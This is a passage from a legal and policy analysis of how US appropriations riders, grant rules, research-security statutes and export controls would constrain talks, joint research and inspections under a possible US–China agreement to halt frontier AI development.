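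The department accepted that Congress has significant foreign affairs powers, including over trade, war, aid and immigration. Defenders of the rider can also cite Congress's power over spending, since the Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only if Congress has appropriated it by law. On their view, Congress can decide whether public money pays for talks with China, even though the President may say what he likes to Beijing.

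On the choice of agents, the Justice Department argued that Holdren's scientific reputation and official titles let the President signal how seriously he took science in relations with China, and that barring Holdren would prevent this. The department had made a similar argument in 2009 against a law that kept State Department staff off delegations to some United Nations bodies.

But OSTP exists only because Congress created it in 1976 and pays for it every year. A spending ban on one small office still lets the President send diplomats or Treasury officials, and the Strategic and Economic Dialogue could have gone ahead without Holdren. This is probably the weakest part of the department's case against such a narrow ban. The case would be much stronger if Congress barred every agency from paying for talks with China, because the President would then have nobody to send.

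The hardest disagreement is about the funding condition. The Justice Department conceded that Congress may refuse to appropriate money, and limited its conclusion to cases where Congress has "otherwise appropriated funds". OSTP had a general budget for staff and expenses, including up to $2,500 for official receptions. In the department's view, Congress had supplied the money and was using the funding condition to try to control how the President used it.

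The Antideficiency Act supports the opposite view. GAO has long held that when Congress prohibits a use of an agency's money, the amount available for that use is zero. OSTP therefore overspent by the full $3,500. The President's power to conduct diplomacy does not obviously let him pay for it with money that Congress has withheld.

So a court would have to decide whether barring an agency from spending its money on a certain meeting differs from giving it no money for that meeting. The effect on the budget is the same, but if Congress could attach any condition it liked, it could take over powers that the Constitution gives to the President. The Justice Department cited a Supreme Court justice's remark that Congress could not impair the pardon power by refusing to pay for pen and paper. But if presidents may ignore every condition that touches diplomacy, as the department's position implies,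 Congress can restrain them only by cutting off the money altogether, which would also stop work that Congress supports.

### What the Supreme Court decided in 2015

Four years later, in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled on a related conflict. In 2002 Congress had ordered the State Department to record "Israel" as the birthplace of any American born in Jerusalem who asked for it. The department refused for Menachem Zivotofsky, because the United States then recognised no country's sovereignty over the city. The Court held, by six votes to three, that only the President can recognise foreign states and their borders, and that Congress could not make him contradict his position in a passport. The Congressional Research Service's *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* notes that the Court had never before struck down a statute for breaching the separation of powers in foreign affairs.

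The justices applied a test from a 1952 opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. Under that test, a President who acts against a statute can rely only on his own constitutional powers, minus whatever powers Congress has over the matter, so he wins only if his power is exclusive. An OSTP director who ignored the Wolf Amendment would need to pass the same test. The Court's ruling on recognition would not help the director, because the United States has recognised the People's Republic of China since 1979 and the amendment does not affect that recognition.

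The government had also asked the Court to accept the broader claim that the President has "exclusive authority to conduct diplomatic relations", essentially the Justice Department's starting premise in 2011. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, declined, saying that so broad a power raised different issues and that he did not need it to decide the case. He added that Congress's ordinary checks still apply in foreign affairs and that a President could not build an embassy abroad unless Congress paid for it. But he also wrote that the President has a unique role in communicating with foreign governments and can open diplomatic channels on his own.

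Both sides can therefore cite the decision. A 2015 Dorf on Law post was titled *Zivotofsky May Be Remembered as Limiting Exclusive Presidential Power*, while the Congressional Research Service thought the Court's reasoning might favour the executive branch in later disputes. The legal scholar Harlan Cohen, in *Zivotofsky II's Two Visions for Foreign Relations Law*, called the decision's meaning for future cases "something of a puzzle". At most, the Court left the President a respectable argument against a ban on talks, but it did not endorse that argument.

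The Wolf Amendment has not been tested this way in court, mainly because it is hard to find anyone who could sue. Federal courts hear cases only from people who have suffered a particular injury. The Zivotofsky family could at least point to a passport, but courts still dismissed their case, first for lack of standing and then because they considered it a political question, before the Supreme Court revived it in 2012. Holdren's meetings injured nobody in that way, and courts rarely let individual members of Congress sue an agency for disregarding a law they voted for.

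A criminal case could also bring the question before a judge, since knowingly and wilfully violating the Antideficiency Act is a crime. But the Justice Department decides whom to prosecute, and it had told OSTP that the meetings were lawful. The Act also requires an agency to report its violation to the President and Congress, with a copy to GAO, which is embarrassing for the agency but doesn't produce a court ruling.

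### How presidents use signing statements

Without a court ruling to guide them, presidents often state their position in a signing statement, a written comment issued when they sign a bill. In it, the President explains how he will interpret the new law. The statement does not change the statute or bind a court, but the President can use it to tell agencies which provisions he may not follow exactly, and to object to a few lines of a large bill without vetoing it.

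The closest parallel to the Wolf Amendment dates from 1990, when George H. W. Bush objected to a restriction on spending for talks with members of the Palestine Liberation Organization whom he knew to be directly involved in terrorism. The Justice Department noted his objection in its OSTP opinion. His son, George W. Bush, objected more broadly. Bush (2001) said that several provisions of a spending act unconstitutionally limited his conduct of diplomacy. Bush (2005), in *Statement on Signing the Science, State, Justice, Commerce, and Related Agencies Appropriations*, said that the executive branch would treat provisions directing its foreign relations as advisory. The act he was signing was a forerunner of the one that now contains the Wolf Amendment.

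President Trump has continued the practice. In 2017, according to Coherent Babble's catalogue of signing statements, he objected that parts of a sanctions law displaced his exclusive authority to recognise foreign governments, a power the Court had confirmed two years earlier. His most relevant objection is in *Statement on Signing the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (Trump, 2025), which lists five sections that require a certification, notice or report to Congress before certain military or diplomatic actions. He said the executive branch understands such provisions to apply only where advance notice is "feasible" and consistent with his constitutional powers.

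The Wolf Amendment's 30-day certification is a requirement of this kind. If Trump read it the same way, OSTP could send Beijing an urgent warning about an AI system and submit the certification afterward.

President Trump doesn't seem to have objected to the current rider when he signed the act containing it. The White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 4323 and H.R. 6938 Signed into Law* (2026) announced the signing on 23 January and raised no objection. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs minibus spending bill with $6.5 billion in earmarks* reported that the White House said little about the signing but had earlier urged every member of Congress to support the bill. In June 2026, LegiList's directory *Signing Statements* still listed the December 2025 statement on the defence act as the latest.

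A President doesn't lose a constitutional power by failing to mention it, so Trump or a successor could still rely on the 2011 opinion. Either would have a slightly weaker case than Obama had, because OSTP can now certify a meeting instead of waiting for a new law. They could reply that a finding of "no risk" is so hard to make that little has changed. Trump has little reason to contest the restriction now, because the Treasury is leading the talks.

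### From talking to inspecting

Even on the Justice Department's view, the President's power would cover only part of a halt agreement. The department accepted that the rider remains valid for non-diplomatic work, and that Congress may restrict how agencies carry out an agreement once they have negotiated it. For example, it said Congress could refuse to pay for OSTP to take part in a conference where American businesses work out how to meet energy efficiency targets, even if OSTP had negotiated those targets with China. By the same reasoning, Congress could not stop OSTP from negotiating a limit on training compute with Beijing, but it could refuse to pay for OSTP to help American companies stay below that limit.

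The argument is strongest for talks and incident notices, which are clearly communication between governments. The department extended it to the preparations that diplomats need, including staff work, translation, meeting rooms and small gifts. An OSTP lawyer who drafted terms for a joint testing programme could claim the same protection if the negotiators needed her draft.

Inspections are harder to classify. The 2011 innovation dialogue had a working group of company and university experts, whose tasks included monitoring "on the ground" whether each side was keeping its commitments. The department said OSTP staff could support the group insofar as its findings helped officials prepare for further talks. It also said Congress could not bar the staff from evaluating how well an agreement was working if the purpose was to guide later negotiations. A President could use this reasoning to defend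 sending a few Americans to look at a Chinese data centre before the next round of talks. A permanent inspectorate would be harder to defend, because its routine visits would be part of carrying out the agreement.

His lawyers might instead argue that the rider doesn't apply to inspections. The department concluded in 2011 that OSTP could keep its seat on the committee that reviews foreign investments, including Chinese ones, because the rider covers only dealings that are both bilateral and cooperative. But it would be hard to describe inspections as anything other than coordination, even if checking whether China is cheating is not cooperative in spirit, because the two governments would have to agree on schedules, methods and access.

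The President's power to receive foreign envoys does not let him order a private company to admit Chinese inspectors to its American data centres. He would need authority from Congress or the owner's consent. An owner who objected would have the personal stake that was missing in the OSTP dispute of 2011, which never led to a court case. A halt agreement could therefore well end up in court.

The President's claim is even weaker for transfers of technical data. The Constitution expressly gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and export controls rest largely on that power. Under Jackson's test, a court would subtract that power from whatever the President claimed. An American negotiator can describe in general terms what a chip does, but a continuous feed of power readings and network traffic from a data centre to Beijing would be hard to defend as diplomatic conversation,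 and companies rather than diplomats would be supplying it.

Joint construction of monitoring equipment has the least constitutional protection. Engineers would spend years designing, buying and testing devices under contracts that need money from Congress. In Kennedy's example, the President cannot build an embassy without an appropriation, even though an embassy exists to conduct diplomacy, so he could hardly claim a constitutional right to build sensors with China.

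## Limits on joint research with Chinese scientists

Many of the researchers who could design sensors and inspection routines for a halt work at universities on federal grants. The Wolf Amendment affects them mainly when NASA funds their work. For researchers funded by other agencies, the limits on working with a Chinese laboratory come from several research-security statutes and the terms each agency attaches to its grants. In May 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending, proposed a single ban that would cover grants from every agency.

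### The 1979 science and technology agreement

President Jimmy Carter and China's leader Deng Xiaoping signed the US–China Science and Technology Agreement in January 1979, weeks after the two countries opened diplomatic relations. It gives American agencies and Chinese ministries a framework for more detailed agreements on subjects such as crop diseases or earthquakes, with common terms on who owns the results. The agreement doesn't fund or forbid any research, and a university doesn't need it to work with a Chinese partner.

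Supporters of joint research often cite a 1990s study in which American and Chinese health agencies followed almost 250,000 women in China. The study showed that folic acid pills taken around conception greatly reduce spina bifida and similar birth defects. Opponents cite a 2018 project in which the two countries' weather agencies launched research balloons together. Members of the House Select Committee on China cited the project in 2023, a few months after a Chinese surveillance balloon crossed the United States.

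The agreement lapsed in August 2024 after two short extensions. On 13 December 2024 the two governments signed a protocol renewing it for five years from the date it lapsed, so it now runs until August 2029. The State Department said the new version covers only basic research and does not support work on critical and emerging technologies, a category in which it includes AI. The protocol also added terms on researcher safety and data sharing.

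The agreement leaves out AI but does not prohibit cooperation on it. The Commerce Department and a Chinese ministry could still sign a separate agreement to test monitoring equipment, but they would have to negotiate terms on data and intellectual property from scratch. They might try to classify some of the underlying mathematics as "basic research", but testing whether a sensor can detect cheating is applied research by any ordinary definition.

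Congress did not vote on renewing the science agreement with China, because presidents have always treated it as an executive agreement. In September 2024 the House passed a bill that would have required the Secretary of State to send Congress the text of any science agreement with China before making or renewing it. The Senate did not act on the bill, and the agreement was renewed three months later. Advance notice would give opponents time to object but leave the decision with the President. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress can block executive action only by passing a law, which the President can veto. To give Congress control, a bill would have to bar such agreements from taking effect until Congress approves them.

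### What researchers and universities must do now

Congress has so far relied more on disclosure than on prohibition. Under the fiscal 2021 NDAA, the yearly defence policy law, scientists who apply to any federal agency for research money must list all their other support, including any from abroad. If they leave something out, the agency can reject the application or end the grant, and deliberate omissions can lead to prosecution. Section 117 of the Higher Education Act separately requires universities to report large foreign gifts and contracts. An executive order of April 2025 called for stricter enforcement of that requirement and said compliance may affect eligibility for grants, according to National Law Review's *Federal Certification and Contracting Requirements for Colleges and Universities* (2026).

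The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 bars anyone who takes part in a "malign foreign talent recruitment program" from working on a federal research grant. Such a program is sponsored by China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or certain listed institutions, and offers a scientist money, a post or some other benefit in return for doing something improper. The Act's examples include transferring intellectual property without permission, hiding the arrangement from an employer, and signing a contract that is nearly impossible to leave. Scientists must certify every year that they belong to no such program, and their universities must certify that they have told the scientists about the rule.

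Under the Act, an agency's policy may not forbid scientists to publish, attend international conferences, advise foreign students or join research projects based on open and reciprocal exchange. This protection does not apply if an institution or talent programme on a Defense Department list funds or runs the activity.

That list comes from section 1286 of the fiscal 2019 NDAA, as Congress later amended it. The section requires the Secretary of Defense to work with universities on protecting defence research and to publish the names of foreign institutions that pose a threat. Grounds for listing include a record of improper technology transfer and ties to foreign armed forces or intelligence services. The Defense Department published its first list in June 2023, along with a guide for officials who review grant proposals. These officials look at applicants' links to talent programmes, foreign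 funding, patents and dealings with listed organisations. They may then ask for changes, such as dropping a collaborator, or refuse funding.

In the fiscal 2025 NDAA, Congress barred universities from using Defense Department money for fundamental research (work they mean to publish) in collaboration with an institution on the list, unless a senior official grants a waiver. The department funds a good deal of American research on computer security and chips, so the restriction could affect some of the people best qualified to work on verification.

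A few states have added their own limits. Florida's public universities, for example, need approval from a state board before they enter a partnership with an institution in China or six other countries. This requirement applies to an AI project even if a private foundation pays for all of it.

### The proposed ban on federal grant money

On 29 May 2026, OMB and about 40 grant-making agencies published a proposed rewrite of the general rules on federal grants. OMB's *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026) would bar recipients of federal funds and their partners on a grant from spending those funds "to support a bilateral or multilateral collaboration, agreement, program, or activity" with a covered country or entity. The ban would be section 200.220 of title 2 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

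The word "multilateral" makes section 200.220 much broader than the Wolf Amendment. Adding a German university can take a NASA-funded project outside the amendment, but section 200.220 would still apply. Mondaq's *OMB Proposes Sweeping Overhaul Of Federal Assistance Regulations* (2026) understates the change when it describes the section as extending the Wolf Amendment's restrictions on China to all federal assistance.

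OMB names no countries. It covers any country that a statute, an executive order or "other Federal law" designates in one of three ways:

- as a foreign adversary
- as a "country of particular concern"
- as subject to sanctions or restrictions that relate to national security, defence or intelligence

China qualifies under the first heading on several grounds. In 2024, for instance, Congress classed it as a foreign adversary in the law that required the sale of TikTok. It probably qualifies under the other two headings. The second oddly uses "country of particular concern", a term from the International Religious Freedom Act of 1998 that the State Department has applied to Pakistan and Saudi Arabia as well as China. OMB does not explain why it chose this term. The third heading is so loose that lawyers could dispute whether it covers dozens of countries. This uncertainty would matter if other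 countries joined a halt agreement, because a shared research programme might include several partners whose status was unclear.

Covered entities include those that a covered country owns or controls and those that act on its behalf. Most leading Chinese universities are state institutions, so they would almost certainly count. The definition also includes entities with ties to a covered country's military or security services, and entities on certain federal agency lists.

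The ban applies to research, technical help, travel and "indirect costs allocable to such collaborations". Indirect costs are overheads such as buildings, electricity and administration. A university recovers them by adding a percentage, often 50% or more, to the direct costs of each grant. OMB says in its explanation that recipients may still collaborate using non-federal money. But if a professor ran a privately funded project with Chinese colleagues in a laboratory maintained partly with federal overhead payments, her university would have to show that none of those payments supported the project. Universities can do this accounting, but some would probably decide that a small project was not worth the trouble.

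The text has two exceptions. The first applies if a federal statute expressly authorises the activity. The second applies if the agency head or a designee finds that the activity poses no risk to national security and is in the national interest. This second exception is easier to use than the Wolf Amendment's procedure because the agency need not consult the FBI or wait 30 days after notifying Congress, and the finding need not cover economic security. However, the official must still find no risk at all to national security.

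Section 200.220 has gaps that matter for a halt. It binds recipients of grants and similar assistance, so it would not stop federal officials from meeting Chinese officials. It also does not cover procurement contracts, which have their own rules. If the Commerce Department hired a company to build and test sensors with Chinese engineers, the ban would not apply, but a university doing the same work on a grant would need an exception.

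Section 200.202 of the proposal would also affect this research. Agencies would follow a "domestic-first framework", allowing work abroad or by a foreign entity only if they found it justified and in the national interest. One factor in favour would be access to expertise, facilities or data that Americans cannot reasonably get at home. A study of how Chinese data centres behave under inspection fits that description fairly well, but it would still have to comply with section 200.220.

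Political appointees would also review every discretionary grant before an agency awarded it, and peer reviewers' recommendations would remain advisory. Grants would have to advance the President's policy priorities where applicable. Agencies could end a grant if, at the time, they judged that it no longer served the national interest, or suspend it for up to 90 days. A President who wanted a halt could use these powers to favour research on verification. The same President or the next could also use them to cancel a five-year study in its second year after a dispute with Beijing.

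Mondaq's *OMB Proposes Major Overhaul Of Federal Grant-Making Rules* (2026) describes a proposal under which researchers could charge the costs of publishing papers and attending conferences to a grant only with approval. Confidence in a verification method depends partly on whether outside experts can read about it and try to defeat it, so these limits would do some harm even to purely American projects.

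### Objections, comments and the delay

OMB argues that Congress has already found a national security risk for some agencies, and that a uniform rule would reduce that risk for all agencies. It also wants to stop grantees from using overheads or complicated funding structures to get around existing restrictions. In explaining section 200.220, OMB cites the Wolf Amendment but gives no example of harm from a particular collaboration.

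Since 2011, Congress has applied the Wolf Amendment's main prohibition to NASA and OSTP, and in some years to the National Space Council. The same act funds the National Science Foundation (NSF), so Congress could have covered NSF too, but it chose not to. This is an objection to citing Congress in support of extending the restriction by regulation. OMB acknowledges that the amendment directly covers only certain agencies. Such an extension may still be lawful, but OMB would need another source of authority.

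OMB bases its proposal on statutes that let it set financial management policy across the government. National Law Review's *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements* (2026) notes that nobody had read these statutes as letting OMB bind grant recipients directly. Until now, OMB has issued guidance, which each agency had to adopt through its own regulations. In a letter of 1 July 2026, Senate Democrats argued that the proposal exceeds OMB's authority and weakens Congress's control of spending. *The Trump Administration’s Plan To Politicize Federal Grants Would Harm American Health* (2026), from the advocacy group Center for American Progress, claims that the proposal also breaks the laws on rulemaking and violates constitutional rights.

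These objections are mostly to the proposal as a whole, especially the powers of political appointees. A court could strike those down and leave section 200.220 standing. The American Council on Education (2026), which represents universities, noted OMB's statement that if a court blocks one provision, the rest should survive. The ban on collaboration may be among the parts safer from legal challenge, since the government has wide freedom to decide what its grants pay for. An agency could probably write a similar ban into its own grant terms.

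The public response was very large, though the published counts disagree. National Law Review counted nearly 49,000 comments on the government's website on 8 July, five days before the deadline. The headline of Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026) put the total at almost half a million on 20 July. In November, Inside Higher Ed's *Coalition Warns Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (2026) reported at least 164,000, while the science magazine Eos had counted more than 340,000. The counts may differ because the sources differed in how they treated comments that OMB had received but not posted, or mass mailings of the same letter.

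OMB wanted the rule in force by 1 October 2026, the first day of fiscal 2027, but section 157 of the stopgap spending law forbids OMB to issue or finalise this rule, or a substantially similar one, through 11 December. Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026) reports that the Senate passed the stopgap by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, and that President Trump signed it on 2 September. As with the Wolf Amendment, these margins are weak evidence of support for section 157 itself.

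OMB kept working on the rule during the freeze. It consulted Native American tribes on 9 and 10 November and promised to consider their views before taking final action, according to Legal 500's *Tribes* (2026). OMB had not issued a final rule by early December.

Some agencies moved to adopt OMB's proposal before it was final. More than 100 organisations told Congress in November that the Education Department and NSF had proposed rules that mirrored OMB's, and that NASA and the Departments of Agriculture, Energy, and Housing and Urban Development were also trying to adopt parts of the proposal, Inside Higher Ed reported. On 17 November, van Deelen (2026) reported in *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* that NSF had dropped its plan to follow OMB. According to *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026), an appeal from AIBS, an association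 of biologists, NSF removed from its draft guidance the provisions that rested solely on OMB's proposal. NSF can therefore keep its existing checks on foreign ties, which have a basis in statute. It has already begun a closer review of some quantum research proposals and has said that it will extend this to other critical technologies in stages.

What happens after 11 December depends on the next spending law. OMB has prepared for another stopgap, running to 31 March, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). If Congress passes one without repeating section 157, OMB could publish a final rule immediately. AIBS wants Congress to repeat the provision and state clearly that it binds individual agencies as well as OMB. The rule's prospects will worsen in January, when Democrats take control of Congress. Rosa DeLauro, who is in line to chair the House Appropriations Committee,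 insists that any final spending deal must block the rule, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). Such a deal would still need a Republican President's signature, or enough votes to override his veto.

### Bills that would go further

Some members of Congress want to put a ban in statute, which would settle the dispute over OMB's authority. The broadest bill is the SAFE Research Act, which the Select Committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, introduced in 2025. It would make scientists ineligible for federal science funding if they collaborated with anyone affiliated with a hostile foreign entity, whereas OMB's proposal restricts what a grant may pay for. Agencies would check the previous five years for collaboration, which would include joint research, co-authoring a paper and supervising a graduate student.

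The House included the measure in its version of the fiscal 2026 NDAA. Hundreds of academics signed a letter against it, and negotiators left it out of the final act in December 2025. The five-year look-back was perhaps the hardest part to defend, because it would punish people for work that was lawful and often encouraged when they did it.

Another bill, the Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act, followed in May 2026. That month, in its report on NASA, the Select Committee backed a ban tied to a blacklist. This ban is narrower than OMB's, because a university can check a list of names far more easily than it can work out whom the Chinese state controls.

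In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, the bill that would do the most damage to a halt agreement. It would ban trade in AI technology with China and forbid Americans from doing AI research there or with certain Chinese entities. These bans would apply even to work done without federal money, and violators would face heavy fines and possibly prison. The bill has not moved beyond committee.

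None of these bills was law in early December 2026, and any that Congress does not pass by early January will lapse. Their sponsors' best chance is usually to add them to the NDAA, because Congress passes one every year. Akin listed this year's NDAA among Congress's unfinished business.

### Evidence on the costs and on misuse

*Building a Wall Around Science* (2024), by Robert Flynn, Britta Glennon and colleagues, measures some effects of earlier pressure on scientific ties with China. It uses CVs and publication records to compare ethnically Chinese researchers with others before and after relations worsened. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to enter an American PhD programme, and those who did became 4% less likely to stay after graduating. The study also attributes a 2% to 6% fall in the productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in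 the United States to growing hostility towards them. The average productivity of scientists in China did not fall measurably.

*Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), by Yu Xie and colleagues, reports a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, conducted between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% said they would avoid applying for more. People with strong feelings were probably more likely to answer, so the true shares may be lower. The survey also overlapped with the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage that had prosecuted several professors and ended in February 2022.

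Both studies measure a general climate of suspicion, to which visa rules, prosecutions and hostile speeches all contributed, so neither can show what section 200.220 alone would do. Ruixue Jia and colleagues studied a case closer to a rule on grants. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, began investigating scientists who might have hidden foreign ties. Jia's team compared American life scientists who had worked with colleagues in China to those whose foreign co-authors were in other countries. After the investigations began, the first group's output fell relative to the second's, and the gap was larger in fields that depended more on NIH money. Most of these scientists were not under investigation, which suggests that the effects spread well beyond those officials suspected.

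Supporters of tighter rules also have evidence. The NIH investigations found many undisclosed posts and grants in China, and by early 2023 more than 100 scientists had lost their jobs as a result. In 2021 a jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, of lying about his part in a Chinese talent programme. In 2020 prosecutors charged Yanqing Ye, a former student at Boston University, with hiding that she was a lieutenant in China's army and with gathering information for it. She had returned to China and has not stood trial. In September 2025 the Select Committee reported finding about 1,400 papers from the previous two years that credited Defense Department money and had Chinese co-authors. More than half involved organisations tied to China's defence research.

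These cases support disclosure rules and a list of military institutions, both of which the United States already has. They are weaker evidence for a ban on working with any state university in China. Lieber's offence was dishonesty. The committee has shown that defence money paid for work with the wrong partners, but because the papers were public, it has not shown how much China learned beyond what it could have read. A defender of a wider ban would reply that the most damaging transfers are the hardest to detect, and that China's government can order any of its universities to help the army. The difficulty is real, but this argument would justify banning almost any contact, including the contact inspectors would need.

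These limits could do serious harm to work on AI verification even if they had little effect on American science as a whole. Few people understand both AI hardware and arms control, and many American AI researchers come from China. China Daily's *Proposed US rule triggers fears of research decoupling* (2026) reports critics' warnings that OMB's rule could bring the two scientific communities close to a "near-complete decoupling". China Daily is a state newspaper with an obvious interest in the matter, and privately funded work could continue, but the warning is plausible for federally funded research.

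### A professor and her colleague at Tsinghua

Suppose a computer scientist at a private American university has an NSF grant to study partial re-execution, in which an inspector repeats part of a declared computing job. She wants to know whether small numerical differences between the results from different types of chip would let a cheater hide an undeclared job. A colleague at Tsinghua University in Beijing has access to Chinese-made chips that she cannot easily get. He would train a small model whose design is already public and send her the records. She would re-run parts of the job on Nvidia chips, and they would publish the results together.

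A US researcher with NSF funding can probably work with a Tsinghua team on an AI project today. She would have to tell NSF about the team's part in the project and any support it gave her, and certify that she belongs to no malign talent programme. The CHIPS and Science Act protects the open exchange of research results, as long as no listed institution runs the project or pays for it. Her university would also have to confirm that the work qualifies for the fundamental research exemption from export controls. Since the 1979 US-China science and technology agreement leaves out AI, the two universities would need their own contract on data and publication.

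The answer could change with a different funder. If the Defense Department funded her grant, officials would examine her links to China, and she would need a waiver if Tsinghua were on the section 1286 list. If NASA funded it, the Wolf Amendment's restrictions would apply to a paper with only American and Chinese authors.

Under section 200.220, she could not spend the NSF grant on the project without an exception, because Tsinghua is a state university. To grant one, the head of NSF or a designated official would have to find that the project posed no risk to national security. She could argue that the model is public and that the most valuable data would come from China to the United States. But the official might worry that she was teaching Chinese engineers how American inspectors would catch them. Almost any joint test of a verification method carries that risk, and the text of the exception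 does not allow the official to accept it for the sake of a better method.

She could instead ask a private foundation to pay. Her university would then have to keep the hours she and her students work on the project, the computing time they use and the project's overhead account separate from her federal grants. Adding a laboratory in Singapore to the team would not help, because the ban covers multilateral work too.

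The SAFE Research Act would, in practice, rule out even privately funded research with Tsinghua University. Tsinghua would probably count as a hostile foreign entity, so an American scientist who published a joint paper with its researchers could lose all federal science funding for the next five years, whoever had paid for the work. Few scientists would accept that for one experiment. Senator Hawley's bill could make the experiment itself illegal if Tsinghua fell within the bill's list of Chinese entities.

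## Export controls and secrecy laws on technical information

If a private foundation pays for the professor's experiment with Tsinghua, the conditions on federal grants mostly don't apply. Export controls still apply to her, as they do to companies that have never taken a federal grant. For AI, the main statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the executive branch regulate exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations, and issues licences. Anyone who wilfully breaks the rules risks up to 20 years in prison.

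### How an exporter works out whether she needs a licence

The regulations do not cover everything an engineer might tell a Chinese national. They exclude published information, such as anything in a public library or on an open website. They also exclude the results of fundamental research, provided the researchers intend to publish and have accepted no commercial or security restrictions on doing so. A professor who lets a chip company veto her paper may lose this protection. Neither exclusion covers hardware, so she might publish the design of a sensor and still need a licence to send the sensor to Beijing.

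If the information is not excluded, the engineer classifies it using the Commerce Control List, which gives each kind of item a code. Advanced AI chips are 3A090, for example, and computers that contain them are 4A090. Related codes cover the software and technology for developing or producing them. An item with no code of its own can usually go to China without a licence.

"Technology" here means only information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. For many items, information counts as "use" technology only if it covers all of operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing, so an operating manual rarely qualifies. The number of chips in a building and the building's address are not technology under this definition.

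Next, the engineer considers who will receive the item and how they will use it. Even an ordinary item may need a licence if it will serve certain military purposes or if the recipient is on the Entity List, Commerce's list of restricted foreign organisations. The department added 140 names in one day in December 2024, according to *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024). In early 2025 it added the AI developer Zhipu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had hosted a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists on AI safety in 2024. For most listed organisations, the licence requirement covers everything subject to the regulations, including office software.

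Anyone who needs a licence and doesn't qualify for an exception applies to the Department of Commerce, which consults the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. If they disagree, the case moves up through committees and can reach the President. The rules require a decision or a referral to the President within 90 days.

The officials follow a published review policy. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse a license unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to grant it. Under case-by-case review, they start with no presumption either way. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved certain chips for China from the first policy to the second. Applicants have to list any remote users in China. The change applies only to "commodities", a term that excludes software and technology, so it did not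 ease the rules for sharing a chip's design. Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200, the best chip it could ship under this policy, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (4 December).

A President who wanted a halt could have his officials change almost all of this quickly. Opponents would struggle to stop him in court, because Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 Act from the usual law on judicial review of agencies.

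### A Chinese inspector in an American data centre

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, giving technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export, known as a deemed export. If Beijing sent an engineer to a data centre in Virginia to check that it holds the 20,000 chips the United States has declared, her hosts could make a deemed export by giving her technology or source code, even though the chips stay where they are.

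Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15* (2016), a visual inspection counts as a release only if it reveals technology or source code. According to University of Pittsburgh guidance, a foreign person in the United States may even operate a controlled machine without a licence. An inspector can therefore count chips, read serial numbers and compare the electricity meter with the declared workload.

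An inspector's requests for explanations can raise export-control problems. Boston College's *Key Definitions* lists site visits, demonstrations and oral briefings among the ways a deemed export can happen. An American engineer explaining why a board draws less power than expected may describe unpublished details of its design. An inspector might also ask to open a chip and photograph its layers to rule out tampering, and the photographs could reveal how the manufacturer built it.

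The hosts would then need to know which control covers the details. The Bureau of Industry and Security states in its regional stability rules that the licence requirement for chipmaking equipment and its technology does not apply to deemed exports. Commerce also excluded deemed exports from its 2022 controls on AI chips, though the hosts would have to confirm that the November 2026 rewrite kept this exclusion. Older controls on processor design do apply to deemed exports, and they can cover some of the same documents.

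For partial re-execution, the inspector may also want to read the developer's source code. Most AI training code has no special classification, so her hosts could show it to her without a licence if she were an ordinary Chinese civil servant, but they would need one if she represented an organisation on the Entity List. The same applies to giving her a password that opens the code, because an act that causes a release requires the same permission as the release itself.

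An inspector's nationality decides which country's rules apply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *15 CFR 734.13* (2016) uses a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so a Chinese-born inspector who had become a Canadian citizen would count as Canadian. The State Department's rules on weapons technology are stricter. According to Boston College, they count every country where a person has ever held citizenship. They would matter if the monitoring equipment used parts designed for weapons. Under a 1990 law passed after the Tiananmen killings, the government suspended licences for arms exports to China, but the President can lift the suspension by reporting to Congress that doing so is in the national interest.

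Today's export rules would therefore probably allow an inspection limited to counting and measuring. The two governments should agree beforehand which questions the hosts may answer. The company would need an export licence before the inspector could take a suspicious chip to a laboratory in Beijing.

### An American engineer with monitoring software

Suppose an engineer in California has written a program that records how heavily each AI chip is used and signs the records so that nobody can alter them unnoticed. She wants a counterpart in Beijing to install it in a Chinese data centre.

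The engineer could avoid most of the rules by publishing the code. Both governments might welcome this, since each could then check it for hidden functions. But publication would also let someone planning to cheat study it for weaknesses, and her employer may not want to give away its work.

If she keeps the code private, e-mailing either the source code or the finished program to Beijing is an export. In California, showing him the source code would also count as an export, but showing him the finished program would not. The classification depends on what the program does. A tool that only reads a chip's activity counters would probably need no licence for an ordinary Chinese recipient. A tool that encrypts its reports comes under the controls on encryption, but digital signatures that only prove a report is genuine do not. The distinction matters because one of the main exceptions for encryption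 is narrower when the user is a foreign government, and her counterpart may well work for one.

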